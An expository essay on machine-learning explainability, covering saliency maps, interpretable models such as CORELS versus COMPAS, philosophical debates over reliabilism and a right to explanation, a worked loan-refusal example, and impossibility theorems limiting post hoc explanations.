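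Whether a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that influenced a network, is an adequate explanation depends on its purpose. Saliency maps can help a developer find out which parts of a picture the network ignores. But they don't show what the network does with the highlighted parts, which is what someone needs to know to understand why it labeled a dog a husky. Rudin gives an example in which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same for one photograph of a dog.

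Developers can check for such gaps by running the model again, but applicants and patients usually can't, and a model's accuracy and an explanation's plausibility are poor guides to whether the explanation is good. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tested LIME, a version of SHAP and a method that removes inputs to see what changes, measuring how faithful, stable and complex the explanations were on 32 datasets. The results did not always correlate with how well the models predicted. They also warn that an explanation can look plausible and still miss how the model reached its output. Making explanations more faithful can also make them harder to use. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), on software that identifies fake reviews, describes explanations that are true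 to the model but unusable, and friendlier ones that are only weakly connected to what the model did.

### How much accuracy interpretable models lose

Much of this difficulty would disappear if interpretable models were always as accurate as opaque ones. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off a myth, at least for structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns such as age or number of convictions. One of her methods, CORELS, searches for the list of rules that minimises this sum:

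share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is how much accuracy the developers will give up for a shorter list. If λ is 0.01, each rule has to reduce the training error by at least one percentage point. So even this method trades accuracy for simplicity, though Rudin claims that the loss of accuracy is usually very small. With data from Broward County, Florida, CORELS produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. The list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

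This comparison shows that courts gain nothing from the secrecy or length of COMPAS, but it provides little evidence about neural networks. COMPAS did not come from machine learning, and Rudin believes that it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Its length also makes errors more likely. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain an error.

Rudin's other examples are more relevant. In a 2018 FICO competition, entrants had to build a black box to predict credit defaults and then explain it, and interpretable models did just as well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions significantly. She also argues on theoretical grounds that limited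 data often allows many different models of nearly equal accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set, and that a larger set is more likely to include a simple model. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists.

Other researchers have found a small loss of accuracy. In a study described in *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Johansson and colleagues compared models on 16 classification tasks from biology and pharmaceutical research. Opaque combinations of many models were slightly more accurate than single decision trees and rule lists. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues also tested whether people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, using two public policy problems. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and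 ease of understanding, but the supposedly interpretable models were no easier for people to understand. If that holds more widely, an organisation could follow Rudin's advice without losing accuracy, but people might not understand its models any better.

More recent results for tabular data are mixed. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Explainable boosting machines, which add up a learned curve for each input, and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula, generally ranked highest at predicting quantities. Methods that searched for the sparsest model took much longer to train. The study compared interpretable methods only with each other, so it does not measure any loss in performance relative to opaque ones.

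*XNNTab* (2025) does make that comparison. It presents a neural network for tabular data, made readable by a sparse autoencoder, which separates the network's internal activity into distinct features. The network beat the usual interpretable models on nearly every dataset. It matched all the main opaque models on two datasets and came slightly below the best on another. On the two where it matched them, the usual interpretable models must have done worse than the opaque ones, which counts against calling the trade-off a myth. Rudin warns that researchers have an incentive to tune rival methods badly, because journals and conferences often reject papers that report small gains. Her warning also applies to papers that introduce a new interpretable model.

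For images, the main interpretable candidates are prototype networks. These compare parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, such as the head of a typical clay-coloured sparrow, and add up the similarities. Rudin reported that they were about as accurate as the ordinary networks her colleagues built them from. *SIDE* (2025) reports high performance for a version with shorter explanations, including on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It also warns that such models can generate misleading explanations. People can follow the final sum, but a neural network still calculates the similarities, and nobody can easily say why it rated two parts as similar.

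The claim has the least support for text. Rudin offers no interpretable substitute for a system that translates or writes, and Fleisher notes that many developers see a significant advantage for deep networks in translation. The trade-off between accuracy and interpretability seems to be real, although Grote and Buchholz observe that many supposed trade-offs in machine learning turn out to be "false dogmas". It is often negligible for tables, uncertain for images and probably large for text.

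Babic and Cohen reject post hoc explanations but accept that interpretable models can be less accurate, and they want institutions to face that loss openly. A milder proposal from Rudin would help institutions do this by requiring organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task. A hospital would then know how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an interpretable model.

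### Simple models that are hard to read

Even a model from an interpretable family may be hard to understand. Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, compares weighted sums with decision trees and finds that people understand them in different ways. In a weighted sum, an extra 10,000 of income has the same effect for every applicant, so a reader who understands the effect for one applicant understands it for all of them. A decision tree divides applicants into groups and gives each group its own answer, which can't be worked out from the answers for other groups. The reader therefore has to start with the whole tree, which is only feasible if the tree is small.

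Räz identifies four things that make a model harder to grasp: more inputs, larger size, more complicated curves for single inputs, and more complex interactions between inputs. Developers often have to accept more of one to get less of another. For example, a lender's model could have an intricate curve for each input and no interactions, or it could have straight segments and let income change the effect of debt. Räz doubts that these two models can be ranked on a single scale of interpretability. An applicant who wants to know the effect of income alone would do better with the first, because its income curve is the same whatever the applicant owes.

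## Whether a reliable system needs to be explained

The lender could also stop looking for a good explanation and rely on test results. Several philosophers argue that if a model has proved accurate, people can be justified in using it without knowing how it reaches its outputs. Others hold that an institution owes people reasons for important decisions about them, even when its decisions are nearly always right.

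### Testing instead of explaining

*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) argues that people who want interpretable models can pursue their underlying aims directly. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) describes three of these aims. One is justification, since a loan officer who acts on a model's output should have grounds for believing it. Krishnan's answer is reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a sufficiently reliable process. Most people trust their eyesight on this basis, without knowing how the brain processes an image.

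Another aim of explanations is to prevent discrimination. Krishnan replies that developers can detect bias by comparing a model's outcomes for different groups, and can often correct it, without understanding the model. This is a strong point, because explanations can mislead people about bias, as ProPublica's model of COMPAS may have done, while comparing error rates requires no guess about what is inside the model. But the comparison can't show which inputs the model used, and some complaints are about those inputs.

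The remaining aim is to help people decide what to do when they disagree with the model. Krishnan suggests that people only need to know which features the model considered. Buijsman doubts this, because in experiments, people who received feature-importance scores used the system little or no better than people who didn't.

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to algorithms under the name computational reliabilism. Durán justifies trust in an output by the record of how people specified, coded, used and maintained the algorithm, rather than by the usual approach of revealing the functions and variables that produced the output. According to the definition Buijsman quotes, this record should contain "reliability indicators", which come from formal methods, performance metrics, expert competence and research practice. A doctor could then be justified in trusting a chemotherapy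 dose because a reliable system recommended it. Durán and Jongsma (2021), who gave this example, acknowledge that their theory is not meant to remove the system's opacity.

Durán therefore asks for more than a good test score. Buijsman gives the example of a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces. Even if it did well on a test, it would not count as reliable, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality.

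This check is easy for faces because everyone can see what the input is. It is harder for the network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. That network would pass any test in which the wolves were again standing in snow. An expert would reject snow as an indicator, but only after learning that the network used it, which developers discovered with LIME. Computational reliabilism may therefore need explanations during development, even if users of the finished system don't need them. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* likewise treats opacity in medical models as a problem partly because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the cases used to develop it.

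Buijsman also objects that a model's accuracy is not the accuracy of the final decisions, because people usually decide how to use the model's output. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, and could change their answers after seeing the output of a system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9%, while a control group without the system scored 55.5%. When participants disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Buijsman concludes that even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want explanations, though he accepts that this reason disappears if an opaque system leads to better decisions in practice.

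He also separates justification for a belief from justification for an action. A system's good record may justify a loan officer in believing that an applicant will probably default. Whether it also justifies the lender in refusing that applicant without giving a reason is a moral question, which reliabilism, as a theory of knowledge, doesn't answer.

### Decisions that need no explanation

Microsoft, Google and the World Economic Forum have adopted some version of the principle that AI should be explicable, meaning roughly that people should be able to find out the reasons for its decisions. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the principle applies to the wrong thing, because the need for an explanation comes from the decision and the harm it could do, regardless of who or what makes it. He demands a reason when his daughter hits her brother, but accepts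 a shrug when she suddenly starts dancing. The demand for a reason applies to what she did, not to children in general.

Robbins argues that many uses of machine learning need no explanation. A bank's model may lock a credit card until the customer confirms a payment, and he sees no reason to require an explanation for that. He says the same of software that monitors emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It detected them with 93% accuracy, against 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster on average. A ban on inexplicable AI would have kept it out of use. Robbins says the worst it can do is miss an arrest that the operator would have missed anyway. That is true only if operators listen as carefully as before, and he admits in a footnote that they might come to take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong.

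Robbins thinks some decisions, such as refusing a loan, need an explanation. He concludes that opaque machine learning should not make these decisions, however reliable it is, and would instead use rules written by people.

Better explanation methods would not change his mind, because he thinks people can use an explanation to control a decision only if they can tell whether its reasons are acceptable. They know, for example, that height is a bad reason to refuse a loan and that high debt may be a good one. But if they already know which reasons are acceptable, they can write those reasons into an ordinary program and don't need machine learning.

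The last step is not justified, because a lender may know that income, missed payments and debt are all acceptable considerations without knowing that a missed payment should count three times as much as 10,000 of debt. It can learn the weights from past loans and still reject any input it considers improper. CORELS similarly learns its rules from data, and anyone can read them and object to one. Recognising a bad reason is also easier than listing all the good ones in advance. Robbins accepts that explanations can reveal useful considerations nobody had thought of, but he would then write those into an ordinary program too.

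### The comparison with people

Defenders of opaque models often reply that people are opaque too. Zerilli and colleagues, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), warn of a double standard when critics expect more transparency from algorithms than human decision-makers have ever provided. London makes a related argument about medicine, where doctors use some treatments without knowing why they work. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, lists some obstacles to self-knowledge: people can't inspect their own neurons, they remember imperfectly, and they don't notice many of the influences on them.

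Psychologists have found that people misreport their own reasons. Nisbett and Wilson collected much of the early evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their own studies, shoppers were asked to choose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings in a row. The pairs were identical, but 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have had an effect, almost everyone said no.

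In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues got people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Three times per participant, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed the swap immediately in only about 13% of these trials, or about 26% if later claims of suspicion are included. Some justified their choice by details that only the wrong face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

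The experiments involved quick choices with little at stake. A loan officer with a file and written criteria probably knows more about why an application failed than a shopper knows about why they preferred one pair of stockings. Even so, the experiments weaken the argument that machines should have to explain themselves because people reliably give true explanations.

But a stated reason can be useful even if it is wrong about what caused the decision. Suppose the officer says the missed payment was decisive. The applicant can ask whether one missed payment is always enough, or point out that a neighbour with the same record got a loan. The officer then has to withdraw the reason, find a relevant difference between the two cases, or approve the loan. When someone else misses a payment next month, a manager can hold the officer to that reason. All of this is possible even if the officer misremembers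 their own thinking. Buijsman similarly points out that other people can examine and reject our explanations, even though we are not very good at giving them.

A model is easier to test than the officer because the lender can run it again without the missed payment and see exactly what its output would have been, which nobody can do with a person. But the result doesn't commit anyone to deciding later cases the same way. In the lender's small network, a missed payment counted differently at different incomes, and the next version of the network might treat it differently again.

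Language models can answer follow-up questions in words, which may make them seem closer to the officer than they are. In a 2025 study that Mayne summarises in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, language models could not reliably describe circumstances that would have changed their decisions. Mayne warns that their answers can give users a false picture of how they behave. An applicant who asked such a model what to change might be given the wrong target.

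The comparison has also led Günther and Kasirzadeh, cited in Taylor's *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (2023), to the opposite conclusion from Zerilli's. They argue that automated systems should meet a higher standard of transparency than people. Taylor thinks asking for reasons is out of place here. In a passage quoted on downes.ca, Taylor says that asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being, and compares this with asking a cloud why it rained. That may be right about the model, but if anyone owes the applicant reasons, it is the lender, who chose the model and acts on its outputs. The lender's staff can state a rule, answer questions about it, and face consequences if they break it.

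### Knowing the rules

In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) argues that institutions owe people reasons. One of her cases is from Washington, D.C., which in 2009 introduced a complex proprietary model to rate its teachers. The school system used the ratings in deciding whom to fire, and fired teachers could not find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify evaluating people by a measure it could not explain.

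Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To establish one, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that the burden it imposes is tolerable. That interest is "informed self-advocacy", the ability to look after one's own interests within an institution. It includes having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and getting mistakes or unfair decisions corrected. It matters most in institutions that people can't reasonably avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and employers.

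People can have an interest in an explanation even when a system is accurate. Imagine a court with secret laws that convicts only people who have broken them. It would be perfectly reliable, but nobody could take care to obey its laws or object to a law they thought unjust. Vredenburgh notes that punishment is commonly thought legitimate only if people had the chance to avoid it by following the rules. She compares people subject to opaque algorithms with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of.

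A critic could reply that people need only evidence that something has gone wrong, which is easier to provide than an explanation. Kyle Behm's case seems to support this. Several employers turned him down for low-skill jobs after a personality test, and a friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest rating. This was enough for his father to file a discrimination complaint. But his father was a retired lawyer, and Vredenburgh doubts that most people in Behm's position would have known what to do with the information. Someone who knows only that an employer rejected them because of their credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using the score to measure trustworthiness, or that it is probably a poor measure.

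She thinks institutions should state the relevant rules and the main reasons for them, so that people can contest a decision or influence a policy. They should also say what tends to lead to the outcomes the rules reward, such as repaying a loan, so that people can plan. She doesn't think they have to describe every step that led to a particular output.

Her example is an Australian government algorithm used to find overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly across the year. Suppose someone earned 2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then had no work. The algorithm would count about 1,000 of income in each fortnight when they earned nothing and were entitled to benefits, and might send them a bill for repayment. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could challenge their bills without an explanation of how the algorithm had handled their own case.

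That method, though, was simple enough that its fault can be explained in one sentence. Vredenburgh suggests that an institution using a neural network could state the rules of a simpler model that imitates it, while the network still makes the decisions. This has the same problem as other surrogates, whose rules can lead an applicant to make a change that would not improve the network's decision.

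She recognises the danger and proposes providing free experts, like the caseworkers who help people with welfare claims. These experts would also help with Robbins's objection that an applicant who learns their debt-to-income ratio can't tell whether it justifies a refusal. She also proposes adjusting the standard to what is at stake. When an important decision imposes harms or concerns something people are entitled to, institutions must not use an opaque procedure that leaves people unable to learn how to follow the rules. For benefits such as a job, a rougher explanation may be enough, provided it leaves the candidates equally well placed to compete.

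### Arguments against a right

Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases people have no right to an explanation. They consider a right to an explanation of a specific decision, a right based on what a government must be able to justify to the public, and a right to a higher-level explanation of a whole system. They argue that each is unnecessary, impossible to satisfy, or a worse way of getting what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for similar decisions elsewhere in social policy. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would expose an unjustified decision, but think these cases are too rare and scattered to support a right.

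Taylor reaches a similar conclusion by considering what an explanation must achieve. It must identify factors that made a difference to the decision, in a way that helps people judge the decision's fairness, protect their autonomy or assess wider harm to society. Taylor argues that such explanations may be difficult or impossible to get from automated systems, and that institutions should pursue the same goals by evaluating outcomes. This would work well for some of those goals. An auditor can measure whether a model refuses one group more often than another, but group averages are little help to someone planning next year's application, who needs to know about their own prospects.

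Cordasco and Véliz address Vredenburgh's argument most directly. An explanation that helps people defend their interests has to be true, and they must be able to check it. But in some decisions, perhaps including the choice of a chief executive, nobody can state all the criteria in advance, because people discover what matters as they go. Cordasco and Véliz argue that requiring full and checkable reasons in such cases makes the decisions worse, whether people or AI systems make them. They conclude that self-advocacy alone can't support a general right to an explanation, though an institution may still owe one for the sake of legality, fairness or trust. Kim and Routledge, in *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, base the right on trust and connect it with informed consent.

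This is a serious limit on Vredenburgh's argument, but it does not apply to many of her cases. Officials should not be discovering welfare rules, loan criteria or criminal laws as they go. Wasserman Rozen (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, suggests that a right to explanation could sometimes do users more harm than good. That is a reason to be careful about which explanations people receive, and it is compatible with Vredenburgh's view, since she agrees that false explanations are useless or harmful.

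### What 95% accuracy leaves out

Much of this disagreement arises because reliability is a property of many decisions, while a complaint is about one. If a lender tells a refused applicant that its model is 95% accurate, the applicant would usually be wrong to conclude that there is a 5% chance the refusal was a mistake.

Suppose 10,000 people apply for loans, of whom 9,000 would repay and 1,000 would default. A model that is 95% accurate makes 500 mistakes, each of which is either refusing someone who would repay or approving someone who would default. The table shows three invented models that each make 500 mistakes.

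| Model | Would default, refused | Would repay, refused | Total refused | Share of refusals that are mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 550 | 50 | 600 | 8% |
| B | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 25% |
| C | 950 | 450 | 1,400 | 32% |

One in four applicants that model B refuses would have repaid. The lender could tell refused applicants this without explaining how the model works, and it would be more useful than the headline figure.

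The average can also hide differences between groups. If model B is 96% accurate for the 9,000 applicants with regular salaries and 86% accurate for the 1,000 who are self-employed, it makes 360 mistakes in the first group and 140 in the second, again 500 in total. A self-employed applicant could reasonably say that the model is not 95% reliable for people like them. Testing can reveal this too, as Krishnan would point out, but only if someone thinks to test that group. Philosophers have long raised a similar objection to reliabilism, known as the generality problem. Every case belongs to many classes, and reliabilists need a way to decide which class's success rate counts.

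An explanation would help some of the 250 people whom model B wrongly refuses. Suppose that 40 of them have someone else's missed payment on file, and that the model would have approved them without it. If the lender tells them that the missed payment was decisive, they can spot the error. The other 210 have accurate files but would have repaid, and their explanations look just like those of the 750 people who would have defaulted. If none of those 750 has an error on file, an applicant who finds nothing false in the explanation still has a 210 in 960 chance of having been wrongly refused, or about 22%, compared with 25% for all refused applicants.

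An explanation can still be useful to some of the 210. Someone who missed a payment while in hospital, and is now back at work, learns that the missed payment is what they need to discuss with the lender. This only helps if someone there can take the new information into account. Vredenburgh similarly argues that an explanation can't overturn a welfare decision if there is no appeals process.

Karlan and Kugelberg could say that 40 people in 10,000 are too few to justify a right, and that it would be simpler to let applicants check their files. Checking the file would be enough if the model used three inputs. If it used more than 130, as COMPAS does, people would find it hard to check every entry and wouldn't know which errors were worth correcting. The rarity of these cases is not a good reason to withhold explanations, because the lender can't tell in advance who the 40 are and has to explain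 all 1,000 refusals to reach them.

The reliabilist has a further difficulty with refusals. A real lender could not fill in the table, because people who don't get a loan never have the chance to repay it. Its test results come mostly from applicants it approved in the past. It could find out more by approving a random sample of the people it would normally refuse, but it would have to accept the losses. Otherwise, the lender knows least about its reliability where people have most reason to complain, and a successful complaint may be the only sign that it has made a mistake.

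Buijsman describes a way to use an opaque model and still explain refusals. A health insurer uses a model to score each claim and automatically pays those with high scores. Its staff check some of these payments to make sure the model stays accurate. They decide the remaining claims without the model's help and end up paying many of them. Every rejection is therefore made by a person who can give reasons and answer questions. Reliability is enough to justify the automatic payments, which the recipients have no reason to contest. With model B's figures, a lender that did the same would need staff to review 1,000 out of 10,000 applications, and it would lose any advantage the model had over staff in judging the difficult cases.

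## What mathematics rules out

The failures described so far came from particular methods and models, so a better method might avoid them. But some researchers have proved theorems about what no method of a certain kind can do. Each theorem's assumptions determine whether it applies to a refused loan, a chatbot's essay or neither.

### What an explanation adds to the output

Rudin argued informally that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask how much the recipient can learn even from a correct explanation.

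Suppose someone knows only that a model belongs to some class, such as all decision trees with at most three levels of questions. Seeing the model's output for an input rules out every model in the class that would have given a different output. An explanation of the output then rules out any remaining models that it doesn't fit. If it rules out none, Günther and colleagues call it trivial. Repeating the output is trivial, even though it is perfectly faithful, and so is naming the applicant's largest figure without consulting the model.

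An explanation might rule out a few odd models and still leave the recipient almost as ignorant as before. Günther and colleagues therefore call an explanation informative only if the models that fit both the output and the explanation form a less complex set than the models that fit the output alone. This is stricter than the sense used so far, which only required the recipient to learn something about the model.

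Their measure is Rademacher complexity, which is how well a set of functions can fit meaningless labels. To calculate it, draw n random inputs, toss a coin for each one, and label it +1 for heads or −1 for tails. Then find the function f in the set whose outputs match the labels best, and average its score over many draws:

complexity = average of the highest value of (label₁ × f(x₁) + … + labelₙ × f(xₙ)) / n

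If outputs range from −1 to 1, a set that can fit any labels has a complexity of 1, and a single function has a complexity of 0. Suppose the set contains two models, one that approves everyone (+1) and one that refuses everyone (−1), and n is 2. Half the time the two labels agree, and one of the models fits them perfectly. The rest of the time each model gets one label right and one wrong, and scores 0. The complexity is therefore 0.5. A single output would show which model the lender uses, so an explanation would add nothing.

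### A second loan model

A gradient explanation gives the rate at which the score changes with each input, starting from the applicant's own figures. For the lender's original formula, it would give 2 points for every 10,000 of income, −3 for every missed payment and −1 for every 10,000 of debt.

Suppose a second model uses the same formula as the first for incomes between 29,000 and 31,000, but reverses the first model's decision for every other income. The applicant from earlier earns 30,000, so both models refuse them with the same score and the same gradient. If they reapply with an income of 40,000, the first model approves them and the second refuses them again. The applicant could not have told from the explanation which model was being used.

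Günther and colleagues prove that gradients are uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable, which roughly means that its output has no jumps or sharp corners. The second loan model can meet this condition if steep slopes replace its jumps. In the proof, they take the function that best fits the random labels and bend it in a tiny region around the applicant until its gradient there matches the explanation. The random inputs almost certainly lie outside that region, so the function still fits their labels as well as before.

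Counterfactuals fail for a similar reason. "The lender would have approved an income of 40,000" rules out the second model, but not a third that approves exactly 40,000 and refuses 39,990 and 40,010.

SHAP takes the whole population into account by mixing the applicant's figures with other people's, such as this applicant's income with someone else's debt. SHAP values therefore depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one figure with the applicant. If the figures are precise enough, almost no real person shares one. A decision tree of unlimited depth can divide people into groups so small that it can treat everyone else in any way without changing the applicant's SHAP values.

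An anchor is a rule that usually determines the output, together with the share of cases in which it does. For example, a lender might refuse 95% of people who earn under 35,000 and have missed a payment. A deep enough decision tree can place the other 5% anywhere among the people the rule covers.

The same methods become informative if the recipient knows more about the model, or if the explanation comes with a guarantee about a whole neighbourhood of inputs.

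| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that the model is | Informative with a guarantee that |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | any differentiable function | smooth, with a limit on its slopes and on how fast they change | the gradient changes little nearby (if slopes have a limit) |
| SHAP | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth | – |
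| Anchor | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth | the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual | any differentiable function, or a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth | no smaller change would reverse the output |

The theorems are about what the recipient knows about the model, although the paper's title suggests that everything depends on how simple the model is. The loan formula is very simple, but its gradient is uninformative to an applicant who knows only that the model is differentiable. If the lender adds that the model is a weighted sum, the applicant can work out the entire formula from the gradient and the score. This added statement has to be exactly true. If the model is a weighted sum with tiny, steep ripples, the gradient gives only the slope of a ripple and is uninformative again.

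If the lender can guarantee that its counterfactual is the smallest change that would have worked, the applicant knows that the lender would also have refused anyone who differs from them by less than that. Günther and colleagues point out that practical software gives no such guarantee, because it only searches for a nearby input with a different output. And applicants mostly want to know which applications are certain to be approved. For the loan formula, the lender could say that it approves, without exception, anyone with an income of at least 40,000, no more than one missed payment and a debt of no more than 10,000.

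An explanation can be uninformative in this technical sense and still be useful. If the applicant returns with an income of exactly 40,000 and nothing else has changed, the lender will approve the loan, as in the counterfactual. Rademacher complexity doesn't capture this because random inputs almost never land on one exact point. Günther and colleagues anticipate the objection that a local explanation only has to be about one decision. They reply that the methods themselves examine the model's behaviour on other inputs, and that nobody can judge a method by looking at each explanation in isolation. This reply works well for a developer who wants to learn about the model, but less well for an applicant who needs one target and can meet it exactly.

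Günther and colleagues also say that the theory doesn't yet measure how much information an explanation contains. A gradient is fully informative about a weighted sum but uninformative about differentiable functions in general. Between these cases, nobody knows how smooth a model has to be for its gradients to be useful in practice. Developers can build accurate image classifiers that are fairly smooth, so the requirement may be possible to meet. But unless developers provide assurances about smoothness, Günther and colleagues think current local methods are unsuitable for audits and regulation, including under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act. They argue that providing more explanations would not help, because any number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative.

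### How short a complete explanation can be

Someone who had a complete description of the model would have no rival models left to rule out. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a limit on how short such a description can be. For an input x and an output y, with everything measured in bits, their inequality is roughly:

log-perplexity of y + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of y given x − a small correction

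Log-perplexity measures how badly the system predicts the correct output. If the system gives that output a probability of 1/8, its log-perplexity is 3 bits, because 1/8 is ½ × ½ × ½. If it gives that output a probability of 1, its log-perplexity is 0. The explanation has to be completely faithful, which here means that a fixed computer program could use it to calculate the system's probability for every possible output, to any precision. Each character of plain English counts as 7 bits.

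The complexity is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the output from the input. A million repetitions of "01" have very low complexity because one line of code can print them. The shortest program that prints a string of random digits is about as long as the string. The correction is a constant plus a term that grows logarithmically with the explanation's length.

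The proof builds a program from the explanation. The explanation supplies the system's probabilities, and a standard coding scheme can use these to encode the output in about as many bits as the output's log-perplexity. Together, the explanation and the code are enough to produce the output, so they can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. The same inequality holds for averages over many inputs and outputs.

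Suppose someone asks a system for a company's phone list of 300 ten-digit numbers with no pattern. The shortest program that prints the list takes about 10,000 bits. If the system always gets the list right, a completely faithful explanation needs about 1,425 characters, ignoring the constant. If the explanation has only 100 characters, or 700 bits, the log-perplexity must be at least 9,280 bits, so the system would almost never produce the right list. A completely faithful explanation has to be long because it has to contain the phone numbers. "The system repeats a stored list" is short, true and probably what most people want to know, but it isn't complete.

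The bound is trivial for a yes-or-no decision. Suzuki and Wang write about language models and image generators, not such decisions, but this follows from their definitions. A refusal carries one bit, and a tiny program can print one bit whatever the input is. The complexity is therefore never more than a small constant, so the inequality requires no more than a constant amount of explanation, even for a model with trillions of weights. The same is true of the mammogram network, whose four grades take two bits.

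Even for long outputs, the inequality never requires an explanation longer than the output, apart from the constant, because a program can always print the output word for word. At 238 words a minute, the reading speed that Suzuki and Wang use, a person takes in about 7,700 bits a minute and could read the explanation of the phone list in under 90 seconds. For an image whose shortest program is 10 million bits long, the explanation would take nearly 22 hours to read.

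The limit matters most when the right output is long, has no pattern and is largely fixed by the input. Length alone is not enough. A request for a poem has a huge number of acceptable answers, and even an ideal system gives each of them a tiny probability, so the log-perplexity is high and can account for most of the complexity by itself. Suzuki and Wang note that if entropy (the average unpredictability of the outputs) replaces Kolmogorov complexity in the inequality, the result gives no information about the length of explanations.

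Suzuki and Wang add that the theorem also covers explanations of a system's inner workings if its internal values count as part of the output. Even when the system refuses a request, its output is then long. But a system that makes no random choices determines its internal values exactly, so the log-perplexity is 0. The theorem then implies only that a complete description of those values can't be much shorter than the shortest program that reproduces them. This is close to a truism, but it is worth remembering if someone promises a complete account of a large network on one page.

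Nobody can calculate the bound for a real chatbot, because no general method exists for calculating Kolmogorov complexity. Suzuki and Wang hypothesize that no short program writes good text, citing as evidence that programs wrote poorly until large language models arrived. They conclude that developers should explain the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use, and that regulators should assume explanations are always incomplete. They do count a model's published code and weights as a complete explanation, but it is far too long for anyone to read. They leave open how close to completely faithful a short explanation can be.

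### Reading advice into an attribution

Feature attributions are deliberately incomplete, reducing the model's behaviour to one number per input. People often take these numbers as advice. If income counted against an applicant, for example, they may infer that earning more would help. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a large group of methods, such inferences can be no more reliable than guesses.

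These methods are complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, like the −3.5 in the loan example. They are also linear, so if the model just adds up a separate effect for each input, each input gets the attribution it would have had on its own. Both properties hold for SHAP and for Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a straight path from a baseline to the input.

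A small example shows how the advice can fail. Suppose half of all applicants earn 20,000 and half earn 60,000, except for a few applicants like ours. Two models treat debt and missed payments as before and give the following points for income, with straight lines between the values shown.

| Income | Points from model 1 | Points from model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20,000 | 4 | 4 |
| 25,000 | 5 | 7 |
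| 30,000 (the applicant) | 6 | 6 |
| 35,000 | 7 | 5 |
| 60,000 | 12 | 12 |

Under both models, the applicant gets 6 points for income and the average is 8, so SHAP gives income an attribution of −2. But earning 5,000 more would add a point to the applicant's score under model 1 and subtract one under model 2, so nobody can tell from the −2 whether the extra income would raise or lower the score.

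Bilodeau and colleagues treat the recipient as someone running a test, who uses the attributions to decide whether the score rises or falls with income near the applicant. Someone who tosses a coin will correctly identify a rising model half the time and a falling one half the time, so these two rates add up to 1. They prove that no way of reading the attributions can guarantee a higher total for all the models in question. The proof assumes that the baseline includes someone outside the neighbourhood that the recipient is asking about, and that models in the class can bend as sharply as model 2, as ordinary neural networks can.

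The theorem also covers attributions of zero. As with debt in the loan formula, an attribution of zero does not show that a model ignores an input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values (the numbers SHAP calculates) that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

A guarantee for all models is a demanding standard, and a lender's real model may have no kink like the one in model 2, so the theorem alone doesn't show how often attributions mislead people. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this by showing that the methods can also fail on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard tabular and image datasets.

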